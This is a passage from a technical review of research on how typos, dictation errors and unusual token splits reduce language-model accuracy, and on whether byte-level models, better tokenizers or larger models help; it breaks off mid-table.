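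### Which keyboard errors cost most

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) built HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine), a set of 17 programs that alter written questions. Eleven imitate dictation, and six imitate keyboard errors but leave numbers unchanged. Hu and colleagues gave five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters the same questions with and without each alteration. The questions came from six tasks, of which three were school maths, one was Python programming and two were multiple choice. They repeated everything with five random seeds and scored 550,000 answers. The dictation programs did more damage on average than the keyboard programs.

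| Keyboard error | Example | GSM8K maths, points | All six tasks, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter instead of the right one | pazer | −5.1 | −5.9% |
| Neighbouring key instead of the right one | paoer | −4.2 | −5.0% |
| Two letters swapped | sehets | −1.9 | −2.8% |
| Neighbouring key as well as the right one | pasd | −1.3 | −2.1% |
| Letter doubled | papper | −0.6 | −1.4% |
| Space missing | aweek | −1.0 | −0.9% |

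The smallest of these effects are hard to tell from zero. When Hu and colleagues ran the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong because of tiny numerical differences in the computation. Such changes mostly cancel out in an average, but not always completely.

To test how much noise a model tolerates, researchers varied the share of misspelled words from 6% to 100%, with up to three errors in each. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words were misspelled, then fell. When every word contained an error, GSM8K scores were 30 to 40 points lower. This suggests that someone who mistypes one word in ten would hardly notice a difference.

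Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from both typing and dictation to the loss of original tokens. Across 18 kinds of alteration, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of original tokens that survived, but only −0.28 with the share of new tokens. Inserting fillers such as "um" added 46% more tokens but left nearly all the originals in place, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points. A program that compressed a spoken question into a terse one kept only 52% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell by 15.3 points.

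This works well as a rule of thumb, but the alterations vary so much that the correlation mostly reflects the difference between heavy rewriting and light editing. It is less useful for comparing one typo with another. "Pazer" and "papper" both lose the token for "paper", yet wrong letters did far more harm than doubled ones. In a test with more errors, where both kinds changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered performance by 23.8 points, while doubling or swapping them lowered it by 2.4.

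The way errors cluster supports the same conclusion. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%, even though the second text has many more misspelled words and so should have lost more of its original tokens. Hu and colleagues explain that a word with three errors can't be recovered, whereas a word with one error remains readable in context. That explanation is convincing, but it concerns how much of the word is recoverable, which token survival doesn't measure.

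### Attention drawn to the fragments

Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause inside four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K. Each test used 1,000 questions and three random seeds, with noise in 5% to 30% of words. The table shows the four models' average scores with noise in 10% of words.

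| Benchmark | Clean | Fillers added | Neighbouring key | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| PIQA | 79.7 | 79.0 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| HellaSwag | 61.6 | 61.8 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K | 68.6 | 68.2 | 55.7 | 44.4 |

Fillers lengthen the question without damaging any word, and they barely lowered accuracy. Misspellings lowered it by 7 to 24 points. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, also lost accuracy. When 30% of words were misspelled, the four smaller models solved only 19% of the maths problems with key slips and 11% with swaps.

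Zhu and colleagues explain these losses by what they call attention diversion. In each of a language model's layers, attention lets every token take in information from the tokens before it. The attention weights add up to 1, so the more weight the pieces of a misspelled word receive, the less is left for other tokens. With swaps in 10% of words, the damaged tokens received between 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 31% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the attention. In one maths problem, key slips raised the token count from 48 to 63, and the fragments received 67% of the attention in four of Llama's middle layers. The model answered 4, a number copied from the problem, instead of 14.

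However, the amount of diverted attention is a poor predictor of how much performance drops. Llama had the least diversion of the four models but the largest average loss from key slips. As Zhu and colleagues point out, it also diverted less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ but lost far more accuracy on GSM8K. Some of this attention is useful. When they forced the models to give less attention to unusual tokens, GSM8K accuracy fell by up to 31 more points, presumably because a model has to attend to the fragments to work out the word.

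### Restoring attention, content or both

To separate the damage to token content from the damage to attention, Zhu and colleagues took 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters and ran each model on the clean and the misspelled versions. They matched every position in the misspelled text to a position in the clean one. Then they reran the misspelled version with parts of the clean run put back in:

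1. To restore attention, they copied the clean attention scores into every layer. Where several fragments corresponded to one clean token, the fragments shared its attention.
2. To restore content, they replaced the starting vector of each token with the vector of the matching clean token.
3. To restore both, they did the two together.

The table shows the share of lost accuracy that was recovered. Zero means no improvement, 100% means full recovery, and a negative figure means the model did worse than with the typos alone.

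| Model | Points lost to swaps | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% | +56% | +71% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% | +25% | +54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% | −27% | +45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% | +21% | −50% |

Restoring attention alone made three of the four models significantly worse. Restoring content alone helped significantly only in Llama, and restoring both helped in every model but Qwen. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of damage are linked, because correct attention is useless if it leads the model to the wrong content. They think this is why spell-checkers and other repairs recovered so little in their tests.

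The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is rough. With both parts restored, a model has almost everything it had in the clean run, so it should do almost as well. Instead, recovery was about half to 70% of the loss, except in Qwen, which got worse. The procedure itself must do some damage, probably because the two texts differ in length and every fragment of a word receives the same vector. This may also explain some of the harm from restoring attention alone. The swaps could also change digits, in which case restoring content gives the model back the original number, while restoring attention only directs it to the wrong one.

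### Does fragmentation do the damage?

Zhu and colleagues argue that typos hurt performance because they fragment words, not because they make the input longer. Their main control compares typos with neutral padding that adds the same number of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B answered 500 GSM8K problems in each form.

| Input | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 69.4% |
| Fillers added | 63 | 68.6% |
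| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
| Neighbouring key | 62 | 64.2% |
| Letters swapped | 62 | 68.2% |

Key slips scored 2 points below padding of the same length, a difference of ten problems out of 500 that could easily be chance. Swapped letters scored 2 points above the padding, although they fragmented the text just as much as the key slips. The control therefore shows very little either way.

The control's results also conflict with those of the main experiment. With the same model, benchmark and share of words altered, key slips lowered the score by 18 points in the main experiment but 5 in the control, and swaps lowered it by 28 points but 1 in the control. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a control in which typos have so little effect can't be used to explain their larger effect elsewhere.

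Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps don't fit and rely more on a statistical analysis of 4,160 questions that the models had answered correctly without typos. Each standard deviation of extra fragmentation nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer, and almost tripled them after adjusting for the number of added tokens. But the analysis pooled texts with typos in 5% to 30% of their words. Texts with more typos have both more fragments and more wrong letters, so the analysis can't separate their effects.

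Scanning errors are a better test, because they fragment words heavily but usually leave them easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens divided by the number of tokens in the clean text.

| Noise | Fragmentation, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95% | 88% |
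| Misheard words, 20% | 0% | 94% | 89% |
| Neighbouring key, 10% | 3.5% | 90% | 89% |
| Letters swapped, 10% | 4.8% | 79% | 89% |
| Scanning errors, 10% | 6.1% | 91% | 89% |
| Scanning errors, 20% | 15.4% | 93% | 91% |

The scanning errors at 20% caused three times as much fragmentation as the swaps but lowered GSM8K scores by only 2 points, compared with 16 for the swaps. Zhu and colleagues respond that errors do harm only when they split words into fragments that are unfamiliar to the model. They don't measure the fragments' familiarity, so this is a guess made after seeing the result. It also doesn't explain why swaps had no effect on BoolQ, where they produced even more fragments than on GSM8K.

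Whether a swap altered a numeral explains the pattern better. As described earlier, swaps that alter a numeral change the problem itself, and they overturned far more correct answers than other swaps did. Once Zhu and colleagues accounted for this, neither the share of damaged tokens nor the amount of diverted attention helped predict which answers would be overturned.

Comparing the studies also supports this. In HIVE, which protects numbers, swaps did less damage than key slips. They also did less damage to all four of Zhu and colleagues' smaller models on BoolQ, where numbers matter less. Swaps did much more damage than key slips only on GSM8K.

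Protected numbers may also be one reason why HIVE found no loss with up to 12% of words altered, while Zhu and colleagues found large losses at 10%. They can't be the only reason, because scores on PIQA and HellaSwag, which contain little arithmetic, still fell by 13 to 16 points. Hu and colleagues altered only the question, not the answer options or instructions, while Zhu and colleagues don't mention such a limit.

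Where an error falls matters, and not only because some errors alter digits. Zhu and colleagues took maths problems with an irrelevant sentence inserted and swapped letters either in the relevant part or in an irrelevant stretch of the same length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the relevant part and by 2.5 when they were in the irrelevant part, although the model attended to the typos in both cases. Some of the 21 points must come from altered digits, but the small loss from typos in irrelevant text shows that the token fragments they create do little harm merely by being present.

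### How models put words back together

Models have to assemble words from pieces all the time, because many correctly spelled words have no token of their own. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes this process for "unhappiness", which one tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". It reports that attention in the early layers carries information from the first pieces to the last one. The feed-forward network, the part of each layer that transforms every token's vector separately, then retrieves a representation of the whole word. From that point on, the model can treat the last piece as if it were the word.

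Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined when a model can recover a word from its pieces. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and artificially split each into two pieces. Near the end of the model, they measured the similarity between the vector of the last piece and the vector that the intact word produces. A similarity of 1 means that the model has fully recovered the word.

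| Word | Pieces | Similarity to the intact word |
|---|---|---|
| folder | fo + lder | 0.94 |
| food | fo + od | 0.51 |
| poor | po + or | 0.91 |
| error | err + or | 0.48 |

A failed reconstruction changes what the model predicts next. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama predicted much the same continuations as after "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction for the next token matched its top prediction after the intact word 78% of the time for the best-reconstructed fifth of the words, but only 24% of the time for the worst-reconstructed fifth.

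Busigin and Pinter copied parts of the model's calculation from one word to another to find where this process happens. "Poor" and "error" end in the same piece, so the model can only tell them apart by what attention carries over from the first piece. Copying the second layer's attention output from "po" + "or" into the run on "err" + "or" moved the model's later representation towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying the feed-forward network's output closed 53%. So attention carries over the first piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last.

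They found the same division of labour in twelve models, always within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. A simple measurement in those layers also predicts whether the reconstruction will succeed. Given one successful and one failed case from ordinary text, it ranks them correctly 97% of the time.

All these words were correctly spelled, so their pieces still added up to the right letters. With a typo, the model has to correct the pieces as well as combine them. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the correction in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They asked models to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". A program inserted a random character into important words, so that "young" became "youneg" and its one token became "you" and "neg". As a control, they split the correct word into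 the same number of pieces, such as "y" and "oung".

Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, that were more active for the typo than for either the clean word or the control. They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". All the models had many typo neurons in the middle layers. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also had many in the last layers, and Gemma 2 had many in the first. The researchers then switched off the typo neurons in Gemma 2.

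| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | One typo, before | One typo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 96% | 95% | 91% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered scores by at most 2 points, so the typo neurons clearly matter. Their name is misleading, though, because switching them off hurt performance on clean questions at least as much as on misspelled ones. Tsuji and colleagues accept that these neurons probably also handle ordinary grammar and word structure. They reached a similar view of attention heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer. The heads that respond to typos draw on the context broadly instead of focusing on particular tokens, and they also have other uses. Models seem to have no separate spell-checker and to repair typos with the same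 mechanisms they use for all words.

It is less clear how much that machinery relies on context. Tsuji and colleagues argue that the middle layers use the wider context to correct typos, but they infer this mainly from earlier research on what those layers do. The models that Wei and colleagues tested recovered scrambled words without any context, but those words were long, and a short word like "youneg" has fewer letters for a model to identify it by.

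### Correct spelling in unusual pieces

If fragmentation were the main problem, a model should struggle with text that is correctly spelled but split in the wrong places. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this. A tokenizer always splits a given word the same way, but its vocabulary allows many other splits. For example, "cat" could also be "c" and "at", or three single letters. Zheng and colleagues gave three models questions from 20 benchmarks with every word split at random or into single characters. The models had never seen such splits in training.

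| Model | Share of clean score kept, random splits | Share kept, single characters | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, random splits | GSM8K, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3 | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9 | 50.8 | 38.1 |

Qwen's performance held up remarkably well, but OLMo's did not. Fragmentation alone can therefore harm performance, though how much depends heavily on the model. Finer pieces tended to do more harm.

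Llama-3.1-8B lost 20% of its GSM8K score when every word was split into single characters. On misspelled text, in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, it lost 26% when 10% of words contained a key slip and 40% when 10% contained a swap. The two studies used different prompts and had different clean scores, and the swaps changed some of the numbers in the problems. Still, splitting every word did less harm than misspelling a tenth of them. On BoolQ, splitting did more harm than key slips, with a loss of 20% compared with 13%, but on both benchmarks it also broke the text into far more pieces.

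The models seem to treat misspelled words the same way as correctly spelled words split into unusual tokens. When Zheng and colleagues showed Llama one of each and asked which contained the misspelling, it was right 55.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet when they asked it to repeat oddly split words and correct any typos, it recovered the word 92% of the time.

This ability to recognise oddly split words comes from the initial training on large amounts of text. The base version of Llama, which has had no training in answering users, repeated the words almost as well, at 90.8%. But base models treat the odd splits as typos and imitate them. When a request for a recipe was split into single characters, one base model's reply began "I aam glade tio hear". Training on pairs of instructions and answers fixes this because the model learns to reply in normal prose whatever the question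 looks like.

Unusual splits can even help. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left. The model also counted letters more accurately when it received words one character at a time.

These results count against fragmentation being the main cause of the damage from typos. A correctly spelled word split into unusual pieces still has all its letters in the right order, so a good model can usually put it back together, but a misspelled word has lost some of that information. This would explain why a doubled letter does less harm than a replaced one in HIVE, why three errors in one word do more harm than single errors in several, and why a character-level model still suffers from typos. Fragmentation makes the task harder, especially for weaker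 models, but the damage depends mainly on whether the remaining letters and the context are enough to identify the word.

As further support for their view, Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy returned to its clean level when they replaced the fragments with the exact tokens of the clean word. They acknowledge that this had to happen, because the model then receives the clean text. The replacement restores the spelling as well as the tokens, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

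The control that Tsuji and colleagues devised could separate the effect of fragmentation from the effect of the wrong letters. A researcher would give a model the same questions in three forms: clean, misspelled, and correctly spelled but split into as many tokens as the misspelling. Numbers would be the same in all three. The drop in accuracy from the clean form to the split one would show the effect of fragmentation, and any further drop in the misspelled form would show the effect of the wrong letters. Tsuji and colleagues used their split questions only to find neurons and didn't report how accurately the models answered them.

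## Byte-level models and the choice of tokenizer

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, and most other characters take two to four. Typing "shoukd" for "should" changes one byte out of six, while a subword tokenizer may split the misspelling into two or three unrelated tokens.

In a Turkish example from Altıntaş and colleagues, moving the space in "gün sayısı" (day count) one letter to the right swaps two neighbouring bytes. Llama 3.2's tokenizer then splits the text into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The third token, "ay", is the Turkish word for "moon".

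A byte-level model reads bytes directly and has no learned vocabulary, so a typo can't fragment a word into extra subword tokens. The wrong letters are still in the input, though, and they also hurt the character-level model CANINE in Tao and colleagues' test.

### What reading bytes costs

In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) changed Google's multilingual subword model mT5 as little as possible to make it read bytes. An mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average, ranging from 2.5 in Maltese to 9.0 in Khmer. Every layer of ByT5 therefore processes about four times as many positions for the same text, and attention, which compares positions with one another, makes about 17 times as many comparisons. Both models trained on the same number of positions, so ByT5 saw only about a quarter as much text.

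The vocabulary takes up 66% of the parameters in the second-smallest mT5 but 0.1% in the matching byte-level model, ByT5, which uses the freed parameters for larger layers. On GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, the smallest ByT5 scored 80.5 and the smallest mT5 75.6, but the largest ByT5 was slightly behind the largest mT5, at 90.1 to 90.7.

Xue and colleagues report that ByT5 was significantly more robust to corrupted text. It also did better on TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets, where the largest ByT5 model scored 72.0 and the largest comparison model scored 70.8. But it led by about 9 points on DROP, a reading test that requires numerical reasoning, so the informal language of tweets probably doesn't explain its advantage on TweetQA.

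*MANTa* (2022) found a more limited benefit from reading bytes. It compared ByT5 with the subword model T5 on text with 5%, 10% or 15% of bytes randomly deleted, replaced or inserted. The models performed similarly when they had not trained on such noise. After fine-tuning on it, ByT5 performed much better than T5, whose performance fell quickly as the noise increased.

### Grouping bytes into patches

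CANINE, an early character-level model with 150 million parameters, reduced computation by merging neighbouring characters before its main layers. Later models do something similar with bytes. A small network combines the bytes into groups called patches, a large network processes the patches, and another small network turns the large network's output back into bytes. Most of the computation then depends on the number of patches.

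The simplest method starts a new patch every four bytes, but this cuts words at arbitrary points. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, start one where the next byte is hard to predict. A separate model with 100 million parameters gives a probability p(v) to each possible next byte v, and the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

H is close to zero when one byte is almost certain, and highest when all bytes are equally likely. A new patch begins when H passes a fixed threshold or, in the version used for the largest training run, when it rises sharply from one byte to the next. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict. Once the "M" is known, the rest of "Mozart" is easy to predict, so the large network doesn't need to run again for every letter.

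A typo can still move these boundaries, since an unexpected letter often makes the letters after it harder to predict. But the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) also looks up vectors for strings of three to eight bytes. "Asssembly" and "assembly" share the seven-byte string "ssembly", so much of the word remains recognisable wherever the boundaries fall.

BLT's patches average about 4.5 bytes, similar to the 4.4-byte average for Llama 3 tokens, so its large network runs about as often as a subword model would. Patches of 8 bytes would save nearly half the inference computation.

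Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, removed the separate prediction model. Their H-Net learns where to put boundaries as part of its ordinary training:

1. A small encoder turns each byte into a vector that also reflects the bytes before it.
2. A router transforms the vectors of each byte and its predecessor and measures their similarity, s, which runs from −1 to 1. The boundary score is p = ½(1 − s), and a patch starts where p is at least 0.5.
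3. Only the vectors at these boundaries go on to the large network.
4. The output is spread back over all the bytes. If the router was unsure, the model blends neighbouring patches. With p = 0.6, for example, it uses 60% of the new patch and 40% of what came before.

Blending helps training because the proportions of a blend can be adjusted gradually, while a boundary is either present or absent. H-Net's patches average 4.5 to 5 bytes. The large network can be another H-Net that groups patches into larger units, and a two-level version matched a subword model twice its size on standard tasks.

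### Converting a subword model

Training a byte-level model from scratch makes no use of the work already put into subword models. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) instead converted Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model, to a byte-level model. They first froze its main network and trained small networks around it to imitate the tokenizer, using 9.8 billion tokens of text. They then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

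A tokenizer is hard to imitate because where it ends a token can depend on the letters that follow. For example, it may make "Wor" a token in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". Bolmo's boundary predictor therefore reads one byte ahead, which is enough to reproduce more than 99% of the tokenizer's decisions. Bolmo also keeps the original vocabulary and adds the vector of the longest token ending at each byte to that byte's vector.

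With these choices, the conversion takes little compute, but Bolmo would probably divide "asssembly" much as the original tokenizer does. Unlike the original model, Bolmo still has access to each letter.

Bolmo scored slightly higher than Olmo 3 on programming (40.7 against 39.5) but lower on GSM8K (68.0 against 73.1). Bolmo generates text faster than Olmo 3 only when its patches average about 6.6 bytes or more; tokens in its training text average about 4.4 bytes.

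*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (Bao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) converts Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B into H-Nets using 125 billion bytes of text. After the first stage, each model takes bytes as input but still outputs tokens, which the second stage replaces with bytes.

### Accuracy under noise

Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT on HellaSwag, which offers four options per question. They altered the text in five ways:

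- "AntSpeak", which puts everything in capitals with a space between characters
- removing 10% of characters
- making half the characters capitals at random
- repeating 20% of characters up to four times
- putting everything in capitals

All five are synthetic, and only removal and repetition resemble typing errors.

Bao and colleagues used the same alterations. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) also used them in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, where they trained H-Nets and Llama-style models on the same text. Random guessing scores 25%, so the last column of the table shows how much of a model's accuracy above 25% remains under noise.

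| Model | Reads | Clean | Average of five noises | 10% of characters removed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 1 trillion tokens | Tokens | 79.1 | 56.9 | 53.8 | 59% |
| BLT 8B, same data | Bytes | 80.6 | 65.1 | 58.2 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 times the data | Tokens | 80.7 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1.5B, retrained | Tokens | 49.0 | 27.7 | 26.6 | 11% |
| H-Net 1.3B, same data | Bytes | 55.0 | 30.8 | 28.2 | 19% |
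| Qwen3-4B | Tokens | 73.6 | 58.2 | 52.9 | 68% |
| Converted, first stage | Bytes | 72.5 | 56.3 | 55.0 | 66% |
| Converted, second stage | Bytes | 69.7 | 48.9 | 46.4 | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Tokens | 73.8 | 54.1 | 52.0 | 60% |
| Converted, first stage | Bytes | 72.9 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 59% |
| Converted, second stage | Bytes | 71.2 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 55% |

(Pagnoni and colleagues print 64.3 as BLT's noisy average, but its five scores average 65.1, which also fits the 8-point lead they report in their text.)

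The best evidence for byte-level models is the comparison between BLT and the Llama 3 model trained on the same data. BLT was only 1.5 points better on clean text but 8.2 points better under noise. Its largest lead, 12 points, came on AntSpeak, a kind of noise few people would type. With a tenth of the characters missing, BLT lost 22.4 points and Llama 3 lost 25.3, so reading bytes prevented only about a ninth of the loss. Extra computation may also have helped BLT slightly, because Pagnoni and colleagues lowered its entropy threshold at test time, which produces more patches.

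Llama 3.1, a subword model trained on 16 times as much data, scored within a point of BLT's average on noisy input and beat it on AntSpeak. These results suggest that more data can largely replace awareness of bytes for handling noise, though this takes much more training compute. Pagnoni and colleagues, who reported the results, conclude instead that more data can't easily replace it.

H-Net's lead over the subword model fell from 6.0 points on clean text to 3.1 under noise. H-Net therefore lost more points than the subword model, though it kept a larger share of its accuracy above chance. Dang and colleagues conclude that H-Net is far more resilient, but this is hard to establish from scores so close to chance. Their improved H-Net, which gradually increases its patch size during training, scored 31.6 under noise.

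The converted models show that reading bytes doesn't guarantee robustness. After the first stage, they were about as robust as the subword models they came from, and after the second they were less robust. Bao and colleagues found that the first-stage router almost always ended a patch just before a space. This works on ordinary text, but AntSpeak has a space after every letter, so each letter becomes its own patch.

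Bao and colleagues tried two remedies on the converted Llama. Training the router on text without spaces raised the score on text with missing characters from 52.3 to 54.0 and barely changed the clean score. Penalising boundaries at spaces lowered the clean score from 72.9 to 58.5, which reduced the average loss from noise from 19.6 points to 14.5. They describe this as near-immunity to noise, but the share of above-chance accuracy that the model kept fell to 57%.

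They also fine-tuned the first-stage model and the original Llama on noisy HellaSwag questions. The byte-level model then averaged 59.0 under noise and the subword model 57.2. The whole difference came from AntSpeak, on which the subword model stayed at 46.6 after training while the byte-level model rose to 56.1. On the other four alterations, their averages were within 0.2 points of each other, and the subword model was slightly ahead when characters were missing. This subword model evidently adapted to typo-like noise much better than the older T5 did.

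### Why spelling puzzles measure something else

Papers on byte-level models often report CUTE, a set of puzzles about letters and words, alongside noise tests. One puzzle is to add a "z" after every "n" in "not". The byte-level model BLT correctly answered "nzot", while Llama 3 answered "znotz". BLT scored 54.1 on CUTE overall and 99.9 on spelling out words, compared with 27.5 and 1.1 for Llama 3.

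The puzzles require a model to report or rearrange exact letters, while handling typos requires it to recognize the intended word even when some letters are wrong. A model can be better than another at one of these skills and worse at the other. In Pagnoni and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 was much more robust to noise than Llama 3 but scored lower on CUTE, at 20.0.

Training also strongly affects CUTE scores. Bolmo scored 78.6 and Olmo 3 scored 56.9, but Minixhofer and colleagues had added 75 million tokens of puzzles similar to CUTE's to Bolmo's training data. Bolmo still outscored a version of Olmo 3 trained on the same data, so bytes do seem to help with such puzzles. However, three earlier byte-level models scored below the original Olmo 3. These results don't show how Bolmo handles typos.

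### Fourteen models that differ only in tokenizer

Comparing existing models can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because the models usually differ in other ways. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with about a billion parameters each, not counting their vocabularies. The models had the same design, data sources, number of training steps and random starting values, and any token that appeared in several vocabularies had the same initial vector in each. The roughly 100 billion training tokens included 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

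The main test has 40 simple multiple-choice questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", translated into all five languages. The native speakers altered these questions to create their versions. Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. The table gives relative drops, so 0.17 means 17%. The overall figure averages 11 categories, including formulas and decorative characters. The other columns show the categories closest to ordinary noise.

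| Tokenizer | Overall | Spelling and grammar, English | Spelling and grammar, other languages | Typos, scanning and spacing, English | Typos, scanning and spacing, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| ByT5 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| BLOOM | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| XGLM | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
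| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| mBERT | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Phi-3 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Aya | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Tekken | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

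The names refer only to the tokenizers, so the row for GPT-4o describes a small model that uses GPT-4o's tokenizer.

TokenMonster came first although its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English text. ByT5, which reads bytes, tied with three subword tokenizers, Comma, BLOOM and XGLM. ByT5 did somewhat better on ordinary noise than its overall ranking suggests. Averaged over the four noise columns, TokenMonster is first at 0.09, followed by ByT5 and Comma at about 0.11. But Comma, an ordinary subword tokenizer, still did as well as ByT5, and on English typos, scanning and spacing errors ByT5 was barely better than the overall average of 0.15.

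Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster does well because it splits words consistently. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" at the start of a text and another for "hello" after a space. TokenMonster uses the same token for both, and it looks ahead before choosing a split, so a model has fewer versions of each word to learn.

They offer this as speculation, and the experiment can't test it because the tokenizers also differ in vocabulary size, algorithm and training text. Consistent splitting would directly help with changes in spacing or capitals, but it is less clear why it would help with a wrong letter. TokenMonster's model also had lower clean accuracy, and its score on altered word forms outside English went up by 7%. Its lead may partly reflect that lower starting accuracy.

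ByT5 had a different disadvantage, which was that its model was trained on less text. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, but a ByT5 token is a single byte, so its model got about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 278 for Comma and 471 for Gemma 2. To check whether this mattered, the team trained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount affected clean accuracy but didn't explain the differences in robustness. Gemma 2 ranked near the bottom of the table despite being trained on far more text, which also suggests that the amount of text doesn't explain those differences.

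Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table mean little because there are only 40 main questions per language. The gap between TokenMonster and the other tokenizers is larger, but it is based on only one small model per tokenizer.

### Bytes or better tokens

TokSuite left out models that group bytes into patches, because their design can't be separated from the way they divide text. So no experiment here compares BLT or H-Net with TokenMonster. BLT outperformed a subword model trained on the same data, but that model used Llama 3's tokenizer, and Llama 3.2's was among the less robust in TokSuite. A more robust subword tokenizer might have narrowed the gap.

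For a new model meant mainly to cope with typos, a better subword tokenizer looks like a simpler first step than a byte-level model. It leaves the rest of the model unchanged and avoids the longer input of ByT5 and the extra networks of BLT and H-Net. Randomly varying how the tokenizer splits words during training is another simple option. The case for byte-level models is stronger where exact letters matter, or where the text contains unusual spacing or capitals that a fixed vocabulary handles badly.

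Converting an existing model to bytes is hard to justify for robustness alone, because Bao and colleagues' fully converted models became more fragile.

Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on subword tokens. Papers from 2026, including those by Bao and colleagues and by Dang and colleagues, still present byte-level models as an emerging alternative. These papers give no evidence that any leading model of late 2026 has switched to bytes.

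## Whether larger models and reasoning help

Few people can choose a tokenizer, but many can pick a larger model or turn on a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Larger models seem to cope better with ordinary typos, although the results of two of the main studies appear to conflict. Two studies on whether reasoning helps have results that actually conflict.

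### Size

Zhao and colleagues tested three model sizes from each of three open families, with MulTypo typos in 10% of words. The table shows their results averaged over all tasks and languages. The clean scores and points lost are calculated from the noisy scores and relative drops they report.

| Model | Parameters | Clean score | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 23.8 | 2.4 | 9.9% |
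| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 51.4 | 2.9 | 5.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 61.4 | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 18.0 | 1.7 | 9.5% |
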